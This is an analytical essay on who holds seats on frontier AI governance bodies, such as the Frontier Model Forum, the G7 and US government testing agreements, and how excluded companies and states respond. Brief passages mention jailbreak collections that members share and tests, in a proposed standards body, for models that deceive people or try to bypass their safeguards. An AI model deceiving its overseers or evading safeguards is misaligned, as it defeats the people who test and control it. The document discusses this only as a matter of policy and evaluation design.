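# Membership of Frontier AI Governance Bodies and the Responses of Those Left Out

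## Who sits on the bodies that govern frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, companies and governments have set up a number of bodies that write safety practices for these models, test them before release or agree on principles for them. Several of these bodies are very small. The main industry group for frontier safety has six members, and the G7, which issued a ministers' statement on AI in 2023, has seven member governments. Smaller laboratories, rival large companies, most states and most civil society groups are affected by these bodies' decisions but have no vote on them. Some may accept the rules, while others may lobby governments, found their own body, sue, campaign or build AI where the rules do not apply.

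A governance body here is any standing arrangement, private or public, that sets, tests or coordinates rules for AI developers. A seat is membership with a formal part in decisions. A group that the body only consults or admits as an observer has no seat. An excluded actor is an organisation or state that is affected by a body's decisions and wants a part in them but has no seat. An abstainer is one that could have joined but chose not to.

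A membership list does not show whether an absent actor was excluded or chose to stay out. A company may be missing because the members turned it down, because it never applied, because it knew it would not meet the conditions for joining, or because it preferred to avoid the commitments. Calling it excluded requires evidence that it wanted to join and could not. The distinction matters because an actor that chose to stay out and lobbies against the body would probably have lobbied anyway, so its lobbying is not a drawback of narrow membership.

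The organisers of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 invited only a handful of civil society organisations, as Global Partners Digital (2023) complained at the time. They let others hold events on the sidelines, but without support or funding, and civil society groups responded with a critical open letter. These groups plainly wanted to be included, but the evidence about companies is usually less clear.

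### Company clubs and the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 as a non-profit that identifies safety practices, supports research and shares information about risks among its members. Their joint announcement opened membership to organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work. It defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Hardly any developer could meet a literal reading of this definition for long, because a model becomes an existing model on the day it is released.

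By September 2024 the Frontier Model Forum was using a looser definition. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months, on ordinary benchmarks or on assessments of high-risk capabilities. A developer can therefore qualify without leading the field, and a company eight months behind the leader normally would. The Forum chose this wording to let in a wider set of companies.

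The full criteria, on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, come under three headings:

- **Capability.** The company must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale. (In 2023 the wording was "develop and deploy".)
- **Safety record.** It must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must show that it reviews safety throughout a model's life and that a review can delay or suspend deployment. It must also support safety research, including evaluations by third parties.
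- **Contribution.** It must take part in workshops and activities, and help to fund the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

A benchmark can settle much of the capability question, but assessing the safety record takes judgement, and the published criteria do not specify who decides. The Forum's board oversees the organisation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each member company, so an applicant would be asking its competitors for admission, at least in the last resort. Four of the six work in policy or public affairs. The founders also promised an advisory board with diverse backgrounds, and the Forum later described one that would draw on academia and civil society, but the annual report names no such board.

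Fees are a smaller barrier, at least for a big company. The Forum is funded by its members, and its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members split the 2025 total equally, each paid about $500,000, which is trivial for Google but a significant expense for a small laboratory.

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024. The Forum required them to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed no later admissions. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026, names the same six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

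A company's absence from a body is weak evidence that it was excluded, as Meta's ten months outside show. When someone reposted the founding announcement by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, one reader took it as a good sign that Meta was "frozen out", because a group that Meta could join without changing its practices would be for show. Another replied that Meta did not seem to be frozen out, and hoped that it would improve its safety work and join. Neither offered evidence that Meta had applied. Meta may have been refused in 2023, waited until it could meet the criteria, or had no interest until 2024.

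It is also unclear whether xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was refused membership or chose not to apply, because the Forum announces admissions but not applications or refusals. If xAI was refused, its safety record is a likelier reason than its capability, since the US government tests its models alongside those of Google and Microsoft. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review by outside experts, gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral, all of them outside the Forum. The Institute's reviewers do not, however, apply the Forum's criteria. Whatever the reason for xAI's absence, a serious safety test for membership has the drawback that it tends to leave out the companies whose practices worry people most.

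The main benefit of belonging to the Frontier Model Forum is information. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. Under the terms described in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, only member firms could take part. By February 2026 they had exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and the Forum had used the arrangement to develop evaluation datasets on dangerous requests. Companies outside the Forum have to discover the same weaknesses themselves or wait for publication. This may change, because the Forum's *Progress Update* includes a plan to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with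 other frontier companies.

Members also help draft the Forum's publications. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole declined to advocate specific policies before Congress, but it responded to US government consultations five times between September 2024 and March 2026. By September 2026 it had also published eighteen issue briefs and five technical reports on topics such as when a model's biological capabilities should trigger extra safeguards. Anyone can read these, but outsiders have no part in the earlier discussions where the six companies settle what counts as good practice. Those discussions matter more if regulators later copy the result.

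Company clubs can be large. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), launched in December 2025 and had 305 member organisations by October 2026, in tiers including Gold, Silver and Associate. It works on interoperability standards, which become more valuable as more firms adopt them. Company clubs for frontier safety have so far been small, and three of the Forum's founders are planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

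### Small groups of states and universal organisations

Among states, the G7 is the clearest example of a closed group. It has no application procedure, and its members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) negotiate and write its statements. The Global Partnership on AI is wider. States join by committing themselves to the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so admission depends on shared values rather than technical strength. Its working groups have co-chairs from government and from science, business and non-governmental organisations, which gives some non-state experts a role that the G7 does not offer. In a 2024 declaration quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the partnership's members conceded that its membership is lopsided by calling for more diversity, with a particular focus on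 low- and middle-income countries.

The most widely quoted measure of who is missing comes from a group of experts whom the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. In its final report of September 2024, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the group counted participation in seven international initiatives outside the UN:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
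- the G20 AI principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- the Global Partnership on AI's ministerial declaration (2022)
- the G7 ministers' statement (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration from the UK summit (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration (2024)

Of the UN's 193 member states, 118 took part in none of the seven initiatives, 44 took part in one or two, and seven took part in all. Participation varied widely by region. All 29 states in the UN's Western European and Others group joined at least one initiative, as did 22 of the 23 in the Eastern European group. But 48 of the 54 states in the African group, 44 of the 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean joined none.

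The Advisory Body counted a state as a participant if it had endorsed the document in question, which is much less than holding a seat. The sample also fixed part of the result in advance. Only G7 members can endorse a G7 statement, so no more than seven states could have endorsed all seven documents. The Advisory Body also left out UN instruments, including two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, one of which had 143 co-sponsors. Most importantly, the figure of 118 counts all absent states and does not show how many asked to take part. Some of those governments surely wanted to, but states with every opportunity also stay away, as the United States and the United Kingdom did when they declined to sign the declaration of the 2025 Paris AI summit.

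Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that merging this patchwork of efforts would be premature, and that many decentralised initiatives suit a fast-changing technology better than one central body. But this doesn't explain why the same seven governments should be in every part of the network.

Universal organisations, by contrast, admit all states. Every UN member state may take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue grew out of the Advisory Body's recommendation for a twice-yearly meeting where governments would share practices, report serious AI incidents voluntarily and discuss scientific findings. That recommendation gave the meeting no power to bind developers. Before the first session, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*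 (2026) proposed that the Dialogue produce a "Roadmap" for global governance, while observing that computing power, data and talent remain heavily concentrated. A small state can therefore make its views heard and build contacts in Geneva, but it gains no early information about models and no access to them.

The figure of 118 is out of date but still in use. Hao Shinan and Liu Jiaqi, writing for the Chinese news site ECNS (2026), cited it in July 2026 in an article that also welcomed the Dialogue as the first forum with a seat for every country. The Dialogue would not change the figure, because it excludes UN bodies. New organisations outside the UN could change it, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed, also in July 2026.

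### Testing agreements with the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works through agreements with individual companies. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and the centre has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five laboratories.

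Under these agreements, government evaluators assess models before and after public release. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what a model can do without restrictions. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

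Under these agreements, the government gets the early access. The companies get test results they can use to improve their products, and direct communication with the office that serves as industry's main contact in Washington. The five companies have no votes, so strictly speaking none of them holds a seat. An agreement also does not protect a company from government restrictions. In June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic, a testing partner for nearly two years, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models.

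That same month, Meta was the only major US developer without an agreement, and officials were pressing it by email to sign. Meta looks like an abstainer because the government wanted it to join, but its response sounds more like negotiating terms than refusing. It told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped to sign soon, according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

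Smaller developers have difficulty even finding out the terms of the government's voluntary testing scheme. President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 for the scheme, in which companies offer certain frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, Wang (2026) reported the next day in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. In late September the White House announced further voluntary commitments, including a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI (the successor to xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia.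 Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, is not among them.

It is also becoming less clear who decides for the government. By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If that arrangement lasts, a company's standing with the president's staff may come to matter as much as its agreement with the testers.

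## Why founders keep a body small, and when outsiders resist

A body's founders pick its first members, and those members usually decide who joins later. The founders' choice tends to last because institutions are hard to change once they exist (Stix, *Foundations for the Future*, 2021). Founders have both good and self-serving reasons for starting small. Outsiders often tolerate being left out.

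### The case for a small body

Small groups agree faster. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the postwar treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut.

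Size explains only part of that difference. As Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) describe in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, tariffs were very high after the war, so the first negotiators had easy cuts to make, while the Uruguay Round also produced agreements on services and intellectual property. But even a much smaller delay would be harmful in AI, where seven years of talks would produce rules for models that nobody uses any more. In AI, a few states also have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know much more than governments. Cihon and colleagues find that either condition tends to prolong negotiations over a new technology.

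The next argument is that few actors produce most of the risk. Adan favours wider membership, but her essay *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* (published by the research organisation GovAI in 2023) sets out this argument fairly. A small set of countries hosts the leading AI companies. If those countries converge on responsible policies, they may remove much of the global danger for now, whatever everyone else does.

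There is a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. It took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members, but they accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main chemicals, according to Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*

This argument supports a small body of the actors that create the most risk, which may be quite different from a small body of allies. The G7 leaves out China, the one leading AI country that Adan places outside the developed world. The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese member either. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and restrict adversaries' access to them. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits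 of a Coalition of Democracies*, notes that Amodei treats universal participation as a long-term hope. Such a coalition may have other merits, but it cannot be justified as covering most of the risk, because it would deliberately exclude a large source of that risk.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to limit some work to a few members. A working jailbreak, or a test result that shows how a model could help someone make a pathogen, is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and each new member brings more people who might leak it. Companies also hesitate to describe weaknesses in their own products to many competitors. These are good reasons for the Forum's members-only sharing agreement and for classified government testing. But they justify closing only the secret work, not excluding outsiders from writing recommendations that the body will publish anyway.

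Finally, rules that a few actors agree on can spread. Adan cites the EU's data protection law, which many non-EU countries imitated, and the global minimum tax, which began in OECD and G20 discussions and now involves more than 130 countries. On this view, founders lose little by starting alone, since they can settle the difficult points first and admit others in stages.

Founders also want to protect the body's prestige, though they are less likely to mention this motive. "Status is a scarce good", the political scientist Rohan Mukherjee remarks in LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), and a club becomes less prestigious as it grows. He is talking about great powers, but a company that can present itself to legislators as one of six responsible frontier developers probably has a similar reason not to want a seventh, which may also be a competitor.

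### The case for bringing outsiders in early

Adan's main reply is that the concentration of risk will not last. As AI development gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, governments that hardly matter to the problem today will matter later. A single country can also expose the whole world to some dangers, for example by failing to stop the publication of software for designing biological weapons, and such software needs comparatively little computing power. A regime of rich countries will therefore need the others eventually, and she expects most regimes that never expand to fail.

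That does not mean the others need seats now, though Adan gives two reasons why waiting is harmful. Governments that feel valued at the start are more likely to stay committed, and early agreements can lock in a framing that later joiners dislike. For instance, a poorer country may see an agreement framed around preventing the spread of dangerous technology as an obstacle to its development. The second reason seems stronger, because an outsider can object to a specific clause however it feels about the process. To support the first, she cites two failed economic treaties, but says only that they "seemingly" faltered because of whom they left out.

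She also predicted that states left out of Western discussions would turn to competing coalitions, and pointed to China's efforts to win over developing countries and the BRICS states' new AI study group. The new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai fits her prediction, but it is weak evidence that exclusion was the cause. China had its own reasons to lead an organisation and might have founded one even if every Western forum had been open to it.

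Adan also points to the expertise of developing countries, whose people label much of the data that AI companies use and whose governments face problems that rich countries meet less often. A body would benefit from this knowledge, but it can hire or consult experts from these countries without giving their governments a vote.

Her argument from fairness does support a vote. A system released in one country can spread misinformation or displace workers anywhere, so the people it affects should have some say in the rules. Stix explains that a coordinating body promotes the interests its members share, so it may, without any ill will, settle on an approach that suits them and damages others. The fairness argument holds even if inclusion makes the body slower and no more effective, so it is a reason to accept some delay, though people will disagree about how much.

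Ryan argues that a closed group will also be less effective. Inspectors must see where dangerous work happens, including in countries the members distrust, and those countries have little reason to admit inspectors under rules they did not help write. He takes the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as his model because its drafters designed it for rivals as well as friends. He admits that wide participation does not guarantee inspection. Negotiations to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention lasted about a decade, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

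The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has nearly universal membership but unequal obligations. Five states may keep nuclear weapons, and the rest may not have them. This inequality has caused lasting resentment, but it also suggests that a body can admit many members without weakening each one's commitments if it sets different obligations for different groups.

### Whether more members mean weaker rules

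Many scholars of international cooperation have assumed a trade-off between a treaty's breadth (how many members it has) and its depth (how much it requires of them). Gilligan explains the reasoning with a model by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Eleven states differ in how much pollution they want to put into a shared body of water, with state 1 wanting the least and state 11 the most. Treaty members set a single limit by majority vote, so the limit is the one the median member prefers. If all eleven states join, that member is state 6. If only states 1 to 5 join, it is state 3, which prefers a much stricter limit, but the other six states have no limit.

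Gilligan shows that this result depends on the single limit. In his own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites. Each state *i* would ideally emit an amount *z* of its own and wants the others to emit nothing. If *x* stands for what a state actually emits, state *i*'s welfare is

U = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − (the sum of the other states' x²).

The proposer offers each of the others a deal just good enough that it will sign and then comply. In Gilligan's example there are five states. Four would each emit 1 unit if left alone, and state 5, the reluctant one, would emit 2. He compares a treaty among all five with a treaty that excludes state 5:

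| Emissions | All five sign | State 5 excluded |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 (the proposer) | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| States 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| State 5 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

States 2, 3 and 4 cut their emissions further when state 5, the reluctant state, joins. They gain so much from its reduction that the proposer can ask more of them in return. State 5 wants high limits for itself but low ones for its neighbours, so its reluctance does not require them to pollute more.

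The treaty is broad and deep, but hardly fair. State 5 cuts its emissions by a third, while states 2 to 4 cut theirs by almost nine-tenths. Drafting the treaty also gives a state a large advantage. When Gilligan makes all five states identical, the proposer still emits 0.49 and each of the others only 0.25. A state admitted after the founders have written the text may get a vote but miss the advantage of drafting.

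A careless developer may be hard to bring into a safety body. In Gilligan's model, State 5 does slightly better if the others exclude it, because it benefits from their cuts without making any. It signs only because Gilligan assumes, as a limitation he acknowledges, that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts, so holding out only prolongs the talks. An AI company can usually stay outside a safety body and benefit from the public trust that other companies' precautions earn, without changing its own practices. Such a company is an abstainer, even if it complains about the membership list.

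How far the argument applies to AI depends on what the body does. The Frontier Model Forum asks each member to publish its own safety guidelines, so members can already hold themselves to different standards, and a less careful newcomer need not lower anyone else's. A single threshold for which models need testing is closer to Gilligan's example of European monetary union, where the trade-off exists because all members share one money supply. Shared secrets are similar, because they are only as safe as the least careful member keeps them.

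Separate terms for each member also take longer to negotiate. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, Thompson and Verdier treat the choice between one agreement for everybody and tailored agreements as the basic one in designing a regime. They argue that a single agreement is wasteful because states' costs differ, but that tailored agreements multiply the negotiating required. The extra negotiating is minor with six companies, but with 193 states it could use up the speed that founders wanted.

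Under the 2015 Paris climate agreement, separate targets did not prevent everyone's commitments from being weakened to admit one member, the United States, which later withdrew. Each state set its own target, much as Gilligan would recommend, but the treaty's legal form had to be the same for all. Cihon and colleagues recount that negotiators left out most binding obligations so that a US president could join without a Senate vote.

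Statistical tests of the trade-off give different results, partly because researchers have asked different questions. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues studied which terms attracted or deterred ratification in more than 200 environmental treaties. Specific obligations reduced the number of states that ratified. Monitoring and enforcement had no significant effect, while offers of assistance and procedures for settling disputes increased participation. These results are encouraging for anyone designing a broad body with some enforcement powers. But the study covers only finished treaties, so it cannot detect demands that negotiators dropped earlier to keep a reluctant state in the talks.

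Bearce and colleagues estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the GATT or the WTO, and compared that effect across years with different numbers of members. Each institution raised trade most when it was smallest, and the effect eventually became statistically insignificant. Bearce and colleagues attribute the decline to consensus decision-making, which gives every member a veto over new rules. That explanation is plausible, but both institutions worked by consensus, so the data cannot show whether a large body with majority voting would have done better.

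Earlier tests found little sign of a trade-off between breadth and depth at the moment of founding. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue nearly the reverse for trade deals among groups of states. They say that large groups make shallow first agreements, but that the problem disappears in later ones. None of this evidence comes from AI. It gives founders some reason to worry about admitting many members with vetoes, but much less reason to worry about the number of members alone.

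### What an excluded actor can do

The economist Albert Hirschman divided the ways people respond to an organisation that disappoints them into two. Members or customers can complain and stay, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. He restated the idea in *Exit, Voice, and the State* (Hirschman, 1978). An excluded actor has no membership to give up, so the terms fit it loosely, but they help to sort its choices:

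- **Accept.** It follows the rules, or at least does not fight them.
- **Ask to join.** It applies for a seat or asks to be heard, which is voice in its friendliest form.
- **Block.** It tries to stop the body or its rules through governments, courts or public opinion. This is voice too, from outside and with hostile intent.
- **Found a rival.** It leaves for an institution of its own and tries to take others along.
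- **Ignore.** It carries on where the rules do not reach, which is the plainest kind of exit.

An actor can do several of these at once. A company may apply for a seat while its lobbyists work against the body, partly to get better terms.

Hirschman borrows a scene from Rousseau in which two people quarrel over a meal. Before fighting, each considers whether it would be harder to win or to find food elsewhere. Where food is plentiful, the loser of a brief scuffle walks away. Hirschman found the same pattern in anthropologists' accounts of small bands in Brazil and Africa, whose members settled disputes by moving to another band. He concluded that where leaving is easy, people put little effort into politics. An outsider with a good alternative may therefore cause a governance body surprisingly little trouble, but it won't follow the body's rules.

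Hirschman observed, however, that in modern societies the ability to leave depends on income and wealth. A large company can afford to train its own models, join another club or move some of its work abroad. A small state that relies on models made elsewhere can do very little, so its silence should not be taken as agreement. The body's members are also unlikely to change course when a weak actor leaves. Hirschman suspected that bands were often relieved when someone left after a quarrel, and that they were more likely to improve when they were losing people to better-run groups.

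Threats to leave may be more common than departures. According to a book presented on the Cambridge University Press blog, withdrawals from international organisations are infrequent and have not increased over time, and states that want change use them as a negotiating strategy.

Governments sometimes join a body they would prefer did not exist. In *Interstate Cooperation and the Hidden Face of Power*, Gruber (1999) argues that this happened with the European Monetary System, an arrangement to keep European exchange rates stable. Italy and the United Kingdom would have preferred no system at all, but France and Germany were able to create one without them. Once they did, Italy and the United Kingdom could only join or be left behind. Both joined voluntarily because it was the less bad option, but still considered themselves worse off than before the system existed.

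Gruber calls this go-it-alone power, and in *Rationalist Approaches to International Cooperation* (Gruber, 1999) he extends the argument to firms. The argument weakens the claim that starting alone does no harm if the founders' rules later spread. A country may adopt the minimum tax because it likes it, or because other countries' adoption has made staying out expensive. A small laboratory may adopt the safety practices of six large competitors because its customers have come to expect them. In both cases, the rising number of adopters is weak evidence of consent. A better test is whether the newcomer would have wanted the body to exist, though few governments or companies will answer that candidly.

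Founders may still make some allowance for reluctant members. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2005) notes that the monetary system's rules allowed governments to readjust their exchange rates from time to time. Gruber thinks powerful founders leave such terms open on purpose, because members who can soften the rules later are less likely to attack the whole arrangement. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with a new insight into why states join, but disputes his explanation of why international institutions have grown in number and strength.

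### When blocking pays

Whether an outsider accepts a body's rules or fights them depends partly on how much each choice would burden it. The following rule illustrates this with invented numbers and is not a published result.

Suppose the members' rules would cost an outsider *L*. An attempt to block them costs *c*, whether or not it works, and succeeds with probability *p*. If the outsider accepts the rules, it loses *L*. If it fights, it pays *c* and still suffers *L* when it fails, so its expected loss is c + (1 − p)L. Fighting is the cheaper course when

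c + (1 − p)L < L, which simplifies to **c < pL**.

The outsider blocks when its loss, *L*, exceeds *c*/*p*. A seat can prevent this by giving the outsider enough influence over the rules to reduce *L*. In the table below, *c* is always 3.

| Situation | L | p | Threshold (c/p) | Expected loss if it blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No seat | 10 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 9.0 | Blocks |
| Seat with real influence | 6 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 6.6 | Accepts |
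| Token seat | 8 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 7.8 | Blocks |
| Real influence, powerful outsider | 6 | 0.8 | 3.75 | 4.2 | Blocks |

The token seat reduces the outsider's loss, but not enough to change its behaviour. The powerful outsider blocks even with the better seat, because it will probably win. To keep it from blocking, the members would have to bring its loss below 3.75, which might mean giving up most of what they wanted from the rules.

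Founders don't need to offer a weak outsider a seat to keep it from resisting. If *p* is only 0.2, the threshold rises to 15, so the outsider accepts a loss of 10 without resisting. Founders who cared only about avoiding obstruction would therefore offer seats to actors of moderate strength and ignore the weakest, who may be the most exposed to the body's decisions. The case for giving the weakest actors seats has to rest on fairness or on the expectation that they will matter later.

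The rule also helps separate the effects of exclusion from what an actor would have done anyway. A company that objects to any regulation may lose 10 with or without a seat, so it would block in either case and its exclusion doesn't explain its resistance. Exclusion matters only when a seat would have reduced the loss from above the threshold to below it. In practice, nobody can observe these quantities directly, and an outsider that wants concessions has an incentive to exaggerate its losses and its chances of success.

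An outsider that can leave has less reason to resist, as Hirschman would expect. Suppose the outsider facing a loss of 10 can move its work beyond the reach of the rules at a cost of 5. The most it can lose is now 5, so with *p* at 0.4, blocking is worth only 2 and costs 3. It therefore develops AI elsewhere instead of trying to block the body, which may be worse for the members than a lawsuit.

Gruber's point applies to the same numbers. The outsider that accepts a seat is better off than it would be outside, but still 6 worse off than if nobody had founded the body.

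A seat can also make obstruction easier, which the table leaves out. Suppose a member loses 6 under the rules and would accept them if its seat carried no veto. If a veto reduces the cost of blocking to 1 and raises the chance of success to 0.6, the member will block, because the expected gain of 3.6 (0.6 × 6) exceeds the cost. Under the GATT, for example, a country that lost a dispute could stop the others from adopting the ruling against it. The WTO's founders removed that power but left every member able to block the appointment of judges to the appeals body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Bearce and colleagues report that the United States blocked appointments repeatedly under Presidents Obama and Trump, and that by December 2019 only one judge was left.

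The rule also assumes that an outsider cares only about its material interests. Mukherjee argues that rising powers want recognition as equals and will make sacrifices to get it. LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* (2022) explains that he expects their response to depend on an institution's openness (how easily a newcomer can become one of its leaders) and procedural fairness (whether it treats the newcomer as impartially as the established powers). He expects a rising power to cooperate with an institution that is open and fair, even at some material sacrifice, and to challenge one that is neither. If the institution is closed but fair, the newcomer tries to widen the criteria for leadership. If it is open but unfair, the newcomer tries to rewrite the rules.

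Japan is his best example. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, it accepted tighter limits on its warships to keep its place beside Britain and the United States, even though the American threat in the western Pacific was growing. Two years later, a US law banned Japanese immigration on racial grounds, and Japan came to reject the whole arrangement. Japan's naval interests alone do not easily explain either decision.

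The American refusal to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris is a less convincing example. European states had rebuffed a US proposal for rules of war at sea, and then Britain and France adopted those rules and added a ban on privateering, the use of private ships in war. Mukherjee attributes the refusal to a sense of betrayal. But the United States had a small navy and relied on private ships, so it also had a good material reason to refuse.

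If outsiders care about status, a token seat may be less effective than it looks. In the example above, an outsider whose seat reduces its material loss to 6 would accept the rules. If it also feels slighted because the founders keep the chair and the drafting to themselves, and it counts the slight as a further loss of 2, its total loss is 8 and it blocks the rules. Mukherjee's evidence concerns states with ambitions to be great powers, and companies may care less about rank for its own sake. Fairer procedures are probably still worth trying with companies, since members can give up much less by adopting them than by weakening the rules.

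## Lobbying governments to block the body

In late summer 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each spoke to President Trump against a plan for an industry-funded AI regulator, and the plan stalled. They reportedly complained that it would give too much power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zuckerberg and Musk may have had reasons other than the regulator's narrow membership, since they had already lobbied in May against a testing scheme that had no members.

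### The proposal for a standards body

The plan was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that makes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. This kind of body is called a self-regulatory organisation. A contributor to Lawfare, a site on law and security, proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. The idea gained prominence on 14 July, when *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, called on the United States to create such a body for AI.

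Under his design, the body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that crossed certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". The rules could cover models from any country, including open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), while start-ups and academics with weaker models would be exempt. Frontier Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

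The tests would check for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. The laboratories would help develop the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs if the situation became serious enough.

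On paper, the body Hassabis proposed is more open than the Frontier Model Forum, because capability is the only admission test and competitors do not assess a company's safety record. But a Frontier Lab would not necessarily have a seat on its board. Hassabis wanted the board to include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and he did not specify who would appoint them or how many seats the companies would get. A company would have good reason to ask about both, because the board's review would be compulsory.

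Hassabis named no supporters in his essay, but he told Axios that the heads of the other major laboratories agreed at a high level and that he hoped to see the body operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Public endorsements followed within a week. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, and the chief executives of the technology companies Block and Box. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both called the proposal thoughtful, and Musk added that it was a good starting point for discussion. Even David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulation, saw merit in it as an alternative to direct government control.

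Some of this support was for the general idea, not Hassabis's version. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told reporters that the plan needed a clear path from voluntary to compulsory testing. Other critics pointed to FINRA, which Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused of favouring the firms that fund it.

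The White House was working on a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to welcome a standards body because it would replace unpredictable orders from Washington. In June the government had restricted foreign access to Anthropic's best models, and OpenAI had made significant changes to a model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought these interventions excessive. Meta had faced no comparable intervention, so it had less to gain.

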